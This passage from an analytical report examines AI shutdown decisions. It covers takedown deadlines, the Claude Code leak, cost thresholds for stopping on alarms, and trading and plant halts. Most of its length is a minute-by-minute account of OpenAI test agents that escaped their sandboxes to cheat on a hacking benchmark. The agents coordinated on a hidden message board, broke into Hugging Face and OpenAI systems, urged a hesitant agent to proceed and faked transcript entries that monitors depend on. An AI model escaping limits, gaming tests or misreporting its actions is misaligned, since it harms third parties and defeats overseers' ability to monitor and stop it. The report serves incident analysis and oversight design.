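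None of these averages shows that TikTok broke a law. The American and Indian limits were not yet in force and do not apply in Europe. Every deadline in the table also runs from a notice, while the averages run from the time of posting. Platforms respond quickly once notified. Truong and colleagues cite company reports for 2024 with a median response below 24 hours, and reports for Germany and Austria in 2022 in which platforms removed 80 per cent of illegal content within 24 hours. The 2024 reports don't separate illegal content from other breaches, and a median below 24 hours could be 20 minutes or 20 hours, so they can't show whether a platform would meet a limit of one hour or three.

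Content therefore seems to spend most of its time online before anyone sends a notice. If a terrorist video stays up for eight days, seven of them before the notice, meeting the one-hour limit would cut its time online by only 12 per cent. It would probably prevent a much smaller share of the views, because most viewers will have watched the video in the first seven days.

Tight deadlines also lead to wrongful removals, because a platform that faces a fine for missing the deadline but not for deleting lawful content has a reason to delete whatever it doubts. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law requiring removal within 24 hours in 2020, partly because it left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases at once and showing doubtful ones to fewer people until a reviewer decides.

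### The Claude Code leak

The same steps apply to leaked software, and a leak at Anthropic tested them. On 31 March 2026, the company released a routine update of its coding tool, Claude Code, that accidentally included a debugging file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files, on Anthropic's own storage. The archive contained no model weights or customer data. A security researcher noticed the leak, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

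Anthropic sent GitHub notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright holders demand removal without going to court. By 1 April, GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including one prominent copy and its entire network of forks, the linked copies that other users make. GitHub disables forks along with the original only if the notice explicitly includes them, a policy it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). A copyright holder can therefore remove thousands of copies with one request, but nobody first checks what each fork contains.

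Many of these forks contained nothing from the leak because they derived from a Claude Code repository that Anthropic itself had made public (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). One developer, Theo, had a fork that held only a small edit he had proposed (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which excluded about 99 per cent of the disabled repositories and allowed GitHub to restore them.

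News reports treated the 8,100 figure as a measure of how far the code had spread. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, refers to more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations". The narrower request suggests that GitHub hosted about a hundred direct copies that Anthropic knew of, and nobody knows how many people had saved one to their own computers. Anthropic also did not send 8,100 notices, although Jenkins's title implies that it did. GitHub received only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

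The code's design stayed public through a rewrite. Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. Claw-Code, as the new version was called, collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and, according to Jenkins, became the fastest-growing repository in the site's history. It was still online at the end of April. Whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright is an open legal question, complicated by reports that Claude wrote about 90 per cent of the original.

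A hash of the original files would not match any file in Claw-Code, because Jin used an AI tool to produce, in one night, a version with the same function but different text. To catch such a copy, a matching system would have to recognise what code does, which is much harder than recognising what it looks like. In 2019, many people using phones and editing software produced 800 versions of the Christchurch video, but each was still recognisably the same recording.

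### Outputs, leaked files and running agents

A platform can delete a harmful AI-generated image, hash it and block exact copies, as it can with any other image. But a model makes a new image for each request, so the hash of one doesn't help to find the next. Grok posted an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute, all from one account, so X could have deleted them in bulk. Images that users had already saved and posted elsewhere would each have needed a separate takedown notice.

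Leaked files also behave like content, except that their value doesn't fade with public attention. Few people watch a week-old video, but week-old source code or model weights are as useful as they were on the first day. Half-life figures for social media posts are therefore of very little use in estimating how long a leaked model stays dangerous.

Stopping a running agent is different because the operator can revoke its credentials without having to find copies. The agent's harm also doesn't decline over time as a post's does. On the curve for #climatescam, a post receives about 70 per cent of its direct responses in the first hour and 0.15 per cent in the twenty-fourth, so removing it a day late achieves little. An agent that sends faulty payments at a steady rate does as much damage in the twenty-fourth hour as in the first, so stopping it a day late still prevents all the faulty payments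 it would have sent after that.

If an agent has published something, its owner has to stop the agent and also deal with what it published. After stopping an agent that posted a company's master password, the owner could request a takedown, but changing the password is quicker and makes every copy useless. A person shown in a sexualised image has no equivalent fix and has to pursue the copies one by one.

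## False alarms, automatic stops and the decision to shut down

Anthropic's takedown notices disabled many repositories that held none of its leaked code, and GitHub could restore them once the company narrowed its request. A mistaken shutdown of a widely used model would disrupt far more people. Fear of this mistake can make the decision the longest part of a shutdown. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic argued for more than four hours before the government put its order in writing, but the one customer who timed the cut-off lost access within about a minute.

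### Why people hesitate

Responders rarely have good evidence at the start of an incident, and Hall points out that they may have to decide before they have all the information. They may also need someone else's agreement. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late-2023 Second Thoughts essay, notes that OpenAI could not have shut down GPT-4 on its own, because Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 service.

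Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. This harms particular people, such as shareholders, staff and customers, who will complain, while the benefit of a lower risk of disaster is spread over everyone else. A successful precaution also leaves no proof that it was needed. Second Thoughts argues that if NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold weather was dangerous.

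People often postpone such decisions in small steps, each of which seems reasonable. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. Managers kept hoping the forecast would stay within safe limits, and by the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

Second Thoughts also cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back under pressure. A reader replied that the board had failed to give a good reason, and that a shutdown with one would hold. That may be right about the board, but responders often don't yet have a good reason in the first hour of an AI incident.

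### When to stop before checking

A responder who receives an alarm can stop the system immediately and investigate afterwards, or leave it running during the investigation. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, W the extra harm if it is real and the responder checks first, and C the cost of a needless stop. Checking first costs pW on average, and stopping first costs (1 − p)C. If the alarm is real, the system has to stop either way, so the cost of interrupting a faulty service doesn't affect the comparison. Stopping first is better when

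pW > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + W).

If a needless stop costs $1 million and waiting could add $20 million of harm, stopping first costs less on average when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, checking first costs $2 million on average and stopping first costs $900,000. At 2 per cent, checking first costs $400,000 and stopping first costs $980,000. A responder who waits until the alarm is more likely real than false will therefore wait far too long in this case.

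The threshold is lower when the harm grows faster. In the table, the harm has reached $100,000 when the alarm sounds, checking takes two hours, and a needless stop still costs $1 million.

| Doubling time | Extra harm during the check | Stop first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $100,000 | 91% |
| 1 hour | $300,000 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | $1.5 million | 40% |
| 15 minutes | $25.5 million | 4% |

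A quicker check reduces the need to stop on weak evidence. If responders could check in one hour instead of two, the threshold in the last row would rise from 4 to 40 per cent. The threshold also rises near saturation, when little harm is left to prevent.

For a single irreversible act, W is the damage multiplied by the chance that the act happens during the check. If an intruder is equally likely to publish secrets worth $20 million at any moment in a ten-hour window, a half-hour check adds $1 million of expected harm, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If the secrets are already public and the intruder can do nothing worse, W is zero and there is no reason to stop before checking.

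W should include only harm that the shutdown would prevent. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that withdrawing Anthropic's models achieved less than it seemed to, because other models were approaching the same abilities. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three, though ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. If attackers can switch to a close substitute, W is much smaller than the damage they could do with the withdrawn model.

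### The price of frequent false alarms

A monitor that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If it checks a service once a minute and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 53 false alarms a year. With one real incident a year, p is only about 2 per cent. Stopping first would then cost $53 million a year in needless stops, compared with $20 million of extra harm from checking first. If only one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, needless stops would cost about $5 million a year, and stopping first would be cheaper.

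The break-even point is W/C false alarms for every real one, or 20 in this example. This assumes each false alarm costs the same as the last, which is probably optimistic. Staff who have seen dozens of false alarms are likely to doubt the real one, and customers may leave a service that keeps stopping.

### Trading halts and plant shutdowns

American stock exchanges automatically halt all trading if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., in which case trading continues. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. According to the broker TD Ameritrade, these halts interrupted trading on four days in March 2020.

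Individual stocks have a faster mechanism. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9 per cent in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered. Two years later, the SEC approved a rule that keeps each stock's price within a band around its average over the preceding five minutes. The narrowest bands are 5 per cent either way. If the price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

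These halts can trigger one another. On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a sell-off kept many stocks from opening on time in New York. Exchange-traded funds, which hold many stocks but trade like one, then fell sharply because investors lacked prices for nearly half of what the funds held. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* lists 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq stocks had opened on schedule.

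Bad data can trigger a halt when nothing is wrong with the market. On 3 June 2024, a faulty software update led the New York Stock Exchange to halt trading in about 40 stocks by mistake and display a 99 per cent fall in Berkshire Hathaway. Fortune (2024) reports that the exchange fixed the problem in roughly 45 minutes by switching to a backup data centre with a different version of the software. According to the exchange's notice, reproduced in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities*, the cause was incorrect price bands. Staff then had to work out which of the morning's halts were mistaken.

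Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Feldgoise and colleagues cite them as a precedent for AI kill switches. In a simple version, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a controller compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve closes without an operator's approval if the pressure exceeds the limit.

A faulty sensor can shut down a healthy plant or miss a real danger. Engineers can reduce both errors by installing three sensors and acting when two agree. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of a false reading and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is about 0.03 per cent. The generator controllers in Google's London data centre did not fail independently, because both used identical logic. Three copies of one AI monitor reading the same text could also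 easily make the same mistake.

### What an AI trigger would measure

Price and pressure are easy to use as triggers because instruments measure them continuously and experts can agree on a limit beforehand. A trading halt also ends automatically after a few minutes, and exchanges can cancel bad trades, so a false alarm does relatively little harm. With AI, someone has to judge whether an output or a plan is harmful, and the system may disguise what it is doing. Anthropic tested its AI monitor on 40 simulated acts of sabotage in ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor missed the same half of them in every trial and caught only eight every time.

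False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. If a model answers a million calls a minute, 10 of them harmfully, a filter that catches all 10 but also flags one in 1,000 harmless calls will flag about 1,010 calls a minute, of which 1 per cent are harmful. If wrongly refusing a call costs 10 cents and a harmful answer does $100 of damage, refusing a call is worthwhile when its chance of being harmful is above about 0.1 per cent, so the filter should refuse every call it flags. But a 1 per cent chance that a flagged call is harmful would be far too weak a reason to withdraw the model from everyone.

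Counting the flags wouldn't help much either. If a fault doubled the harmful answers from 10 to 20 a minute, the count would rise from 1,010 to 1,020, but it already varies by about 30 by chance from minute to minute. Even with perfectly steady traffic, it would take about an hour to detect the rise.

Automatic stops work better when they respond to actions a program can count, such as deletions, payments or newly published packages. Knight Capital's $2 million position limit could have served as such a trigger. A limit on deletions can stop an agent before anyone knows whether it is malicious, mistaken or doing an unusually large but legitimate job. Such limits can't detect a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, because the number of answers stays normal.

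### The case for and against automatic shutdown

The best reason to automate a shutdown is that some harms finish before a person can respond. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded moved to a second machine in 27 seconds, and a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. An automatic rule also lets a company weigh the downsides in advance, without customers and executives pressing the person on duty to wait. Under OpenAI's compromise, responders pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

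The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), whose writers describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, warns that a mandatory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without stopping a rogue AI. It recommends that regulators concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience instead. Better testing would prevent some incidents, but OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had done well in a trial, so companies also need a way to stop a system that passed its tests.

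An attacker who learned how to set off an automatic shutdown could cause an outage without breaking into anything. In the earlier example, each fake alarm would cost the company $1 million. If the company raised its threshold in response, the attacker could send enough fake alarms to make it ignore a real one. Requiring two different kinds of evidence would make this harder. So would limiting the automatic stop to the account that caused the alarm, since an attacker would then mostly shut down their own access.

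Even a justified stop can hurt people who depend on the service. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises the Fable 5 order for giving users no warning or transition period, and says it ended up hurting the people who defend computer systems against attack. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, writes that a model businesses had built their work around disappeared overnight. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for shutdowns, which could disrupt daily operations worldwide.

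In a hospital, a needless stop could injure a patient. If staff rely on an AI tool to warn them about patients who are getting worse, an abrupt shutdown at night removes the warnings when few people are on duty to watch those patients. A higher C, the cost of a needless stop, raises the threshold for shutting down. If C rose from $1 million to $20 million, responders should wait until the alarm was at least as likely to be real as false. A hospital can lower C in advance by keeping a manual procedure and practising it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health systems now design a tool's kill switch before they launch it. Second Thoughts argues for keeping any advanced AI that might have to be shut down out of critical systems altogether.

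### Slowing, isolating and read-only operation

Many incidents can be handled without shutting a system down completely. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the proposed American law aims for a graduated response, in which a developer might slow a system down and reserve a complete stop for catastrophic risks. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School similarly describes a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system.

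Adding a middle option to the stop-or-check rule can lower the expected cost. Suppose that slowing a service to a tenth of its normal speed prevents 90 per cent of the $20 million in extra harm, and that slowing it needlessly costs $200,000, compared with $1 million for stopping it needlessly. If p is below about 1 per cent, responders should leave the service running normally while they check. They should slow it if p is between about 1 and 29 per cent, and stop it if p is higher. At p = 10 per cent, slowing the service costs $380,000 on average, less than half the average cost of stopping it.

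| Measure | What can continue | Harm it reduces | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | All tasks, at a lower rate | Faulty replies, mass deletions, spreading copies | A single large payment or deletion |
| Isolating | Work inside a closed network | Attacks on outside systems, new copies elsewhere | Damage inside the network, copies already outside |
| Read-only operation | Searching and displaying records | Payments, deletions, altered files | Harmful answers, theft of data the agent can read |

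Read-only operation suits the hospital because doctors could still use the agent to look up test results while staff entered new prescriptions themselves. This restriction would not help if the agent had been showing the wrong patient's results. Responders therefore need to know roughly what kind of harm is happening before they choose a partial measure, though they may not need to know its cause.

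### Who should decide

Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted its development paused. The poll gives politicians a reason to seek the authority to order shutdowns, but they can learn little from it about which outages the public would accept.

The four likely candidates have different information and different reasons to get the decision wrong.

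| Party | What it can stop | Advantage | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | An agent, an account or a recent change | Sees the evidence first | Waiting for permission |
| Company executive | A model, for all its users | Can commit the whole company | Giving too much weight to lost revenue |
| Cloud host | A customer's account or machines | Can act without the customer's help | Misjudging what the machines are doing |
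| Government | Several companies' systems, by order | Can consider harm to outsiders | Acting on disputed facts |

People disagree partly because they bear different shares of the cost and the harm. With C at $1 million and W at $20 million, the threshold for society as a whole is 5 per cent. A company that bears the full cost of a needless stop but only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability reached 33 per cent. An official who expects blame for the whole disaster but bears only a tenth of the cost of an outage would act at 0.5 per cent. Both could be reasoning correctly given their positions. Making companies liable for the harm would lower their threshold, and making the government compensate the victims of needless stops would raise the official's threshold.

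A government can act quickly if the law already gives it a suitable power, but its evidence may still be weak. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose an export-licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. He thinks the legal basis for using this power against Fable 5 was plausible, but objects that the order rested on contested technical facts and no clear standard. He wants Congress to set standards and define a process. Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Such an assessment suits a decision about whether to release a model, but would probably take too long once an incident had begun.

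Second Thoughts proposes giving the authority to order a shutdown to an independent group, probably a government body. It compares this group to the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a failing rocket in flight. That officer follows criteria set before the launch and isn't responsible for the mission's success. The comparison fits AI less well because a rocket's course is easy to measure and few people depend on a failing rocket.

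A needless stop does more harm the broader it is, so one party doesn't need to hold all the authority. An automatic rule or an engineer could pause an agent for a few minutes, an executive could withdraw a model for longer, and the government could step in when a company refuses or several companies have to act together. Some businesses are also asking AI suppliers for the contractual right to stop a system, according to TechTarget. Bhargava advises them to decide in advance when they would use that right and how extensive the stop would be.

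Someone also needs clear authority over restarting the system. Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in March 2016. About a week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing. It posted about drugs, then repeated one message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down again.

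## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, hour by hour

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face needed about two and a half days to shut them out, and OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own. Both companies later published timelines, often accurate to the minute, so this is the best-documented case of people racing to stop AI agents. All times are in UTC.

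### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model never meant for release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They got out through an internal package server that they could use to install software.

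The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and came to believe that Hugging Face held useful information about the test. They were trying to get past a check they thought the scoring program made. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

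### Warnings from May to July

Agents in OpenAI's research environment first used the package server to reach the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. They had also begun leaving notes for one another on the server, using it as an improvised message board. An internal team saw both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

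On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The agents had held administrator access to the package server since the previous evening.

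Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day responders found an administrator account the agents had created, and took the server offline. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, without the old message board or the weakness that had given the agents administrator access. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

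OpenAI had removed the agents' notes and closed one route, but it was still running models that had learned to look for other routes. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available.

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before Hugging Face lost any data. OpenAI then took 22 days to stop ExploitGym, apart from the pause in early July. The delay came from deciding to stop it, since the problem had already been detected in June.

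### How many agents took part

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

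The board's membership grew quickly and then slowed. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Three hours later, the number was only 76. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined. Once one agent had shown that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

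Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

These counts are estimates. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they think contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis. They found errors in its work and cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the account of what happened at the company on 19 July comes only from OpenAI.

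### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The earliest took place on other companies' systems, including a computer that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The table combines the two companies' timelines. The 22:43 entry comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

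| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action, on an outside system | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems appear on the message board | 26 min |
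| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 29 min |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers) | 18 h 5 min |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons | About 21 h |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts access | 57 h 36 min |

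According to the table, the agents took 6 hours 36 minutes to get from their first command to administrator access. OpenAI says only that they went from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face says agents first had full control of the rented computer at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI says 11:34. The times probably differ because the companies recovered different logs.

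The damage grew in stages. If Hugging Face had shut the agents out within 11 hours of the first disclosure, they would have had some files and credentials but never run a command on its servers. Shutting them out within 18 hours would have kept them from getting administrator access to the clusters, and doing so within 44 hours would have protected the source code.

For 26 minutes, closing the first hole would have been enough to stop the intrusion. After that, hundreds of agents could read the stolen credentials on the board, so Hugging Face also had to cancel every credential they had obtained.

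Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and nobody knows why. All eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The researchers think an outside process killed the agents, because they all stopped together and had not discussed running out of time. The stoppage may have slowed the attack more than anything either company did on purpose that weekend. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, but the remaining agents still took the source code.

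### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face cut the agents' access on Monday 13 July, by 14:14 at the latest, which was up to 57 hours 36 minutes after the first disclosure of data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to the same Monday, but gives no hour. It is therefore uncertain how much of the delay was spent detecting the intrusion and how much deciding to cut access.

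Some of that time probably passed after Hugging Face's own systems had detected the attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* explains that several security tools detected unusual activity and an AI system combined their signals into a warning, but the warning was not ranked critical enough to wake the response team in time. On this account, the delay was mostly in deciding to respond. In noze's reading, the signals were never combined during the attack, so the delay was in detection. Recorded Future sells tools for connecting such signals, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this failure.

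The timing of the attack may have lengthened the delay. The agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends, though OpenAI does not blame staffing for its delays.

Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. It doesn't say how much time it lost this way, but it does say that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days.

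The cleanup was much larger than the theft. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests they were trying to cheat on, but had not altered its public models or software. However, the agents had also scattered fragments of test code that looked like real malware. Responders could not reliably tell the two apart, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to a post by Rob T. Lee on the website of SANS, a security training organisation.

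Cutting off access protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's servers. Some noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked and decided to wait. One posted the news on the message board for the others.

### From alert to stop at OpenAI

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of its data. By then, agents in OpenAI's research environment had turned to OpenAI's own systems.

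| Time (UTC) | Event at OpenAI | Since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual account activity | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full (root) control of a server | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
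| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but a longer delay would have given them more opportunity to try. Some of the agents active that day came from a different internal model and regained administrator access by reusing keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage. Stopping the earlier agents would therefore not have been enough unless OpenAI had also removed those keys and code.

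On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* had already reported that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's disclosure. A spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not name any, and OpenAI's later timeline supports the report's central claim.

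Shutting down every copy of the research model then took ten more days. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family. But OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the model itself to 25 July, and on 29 July it found another version still running on its own servers, with little traffic, and shut it down.

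OpenAI stopped the first run about 205 hours after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. Stopping the runs as soon as the alert sounded would have shortened the 205 hours by less than 3 per cent. It would have protected OpenAI's secrets but would not have helped Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out six days earlier.

### If today's monitoring had been running

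OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Before the incident, it used them mainly for coding agents and not for tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for two days and had been running commands on the Modal customer's computer for about 20 hours, but they had not found the Hugging Face credentials. A page at the latest time consistent with OpenAI's statement could therefore have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would have come too late to prevent the intrusion on the customer's computer.

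The statement covers only detection. Whether detection would have changed the outcome depends on how staff would have responded. With a day's notice, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have been in time. A response like the one on 27 June would not have helped, because the staff who investigated that alarm understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

The statement is also true only if staff would have taken the page seriously. Cheating is common in AI training and testing, and OpenAI says most of it is as mild as looking up answers on public websites. If a monitor paged staff about every case among tens of thousands of agents, they would soon start ignoring the pages. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. It also used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors it used to review past runs. If the monitor now in use was improved in the same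 way, this attack is an easy test for it.

A monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, misreporting an action or its result. The fakes they found were small experiments meant to fool the automatic scoring rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Neither investigation found agents disguising their written reasoning, which would be a more serious problem for this kind of monitor.

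### If the 30-minute rule had applied

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause by 12:33, just over five hours before responders began stopping runs and 2 hours 10 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets. If the notification had taken the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows for it to reach staff, the pause would have come by 13:03.

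This result depends on responders knowing what to pause. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and staff connected it with ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might have had to pause every test in the research environment. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type, which would allow a narrower pause. The rule would also have to cover alerts like the one on 19 July, which came from a separate security tool, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of chain-of-thought monitoring.

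Pausing a test is less disruptive than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on a test. Under the stop-or-check rule, even a fairly weak alarm would have justified a pause.

The rule could have made a larger difference on 27 June. That alarm was genuine, so the rule, read strictly, would have required a pause 14 days before Hugging Face lost data. Staff could still have called the alarm false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to count an alarm as false only if the agents stayed within their limits, however normal their behaviour seemed for the test. OpenAI is now writing criteria for which behaviours staff must escalate and clarifying who may order a pause.

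A pause also achieves little unless somebody finds the underlying problem before work resumes. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, fixed the weakness it knew about, and restarted the tests. The agents found another way out within about a day.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop tests automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time, as might happen at night. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered the alarm but made the wrong decision.

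### Deployed models

OpenAI's customers use its models under different conditions. The company filters dangerous requests, instructs its agents to stay within bounds, and offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These results are preliminary, and they come from OpenAI's tests of its own products.

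A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven, if it applied evenly. It might work better than that, because most of the agents joined an attack that others had started. It might also work less well, because a few agents can do a lot. A single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

The test also encouraged agents to be unusually persistent. It gave them impossible tasks, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board. One incident under these conditions shows that current models can carry out such an attack without human direction, but it can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would attempt one.

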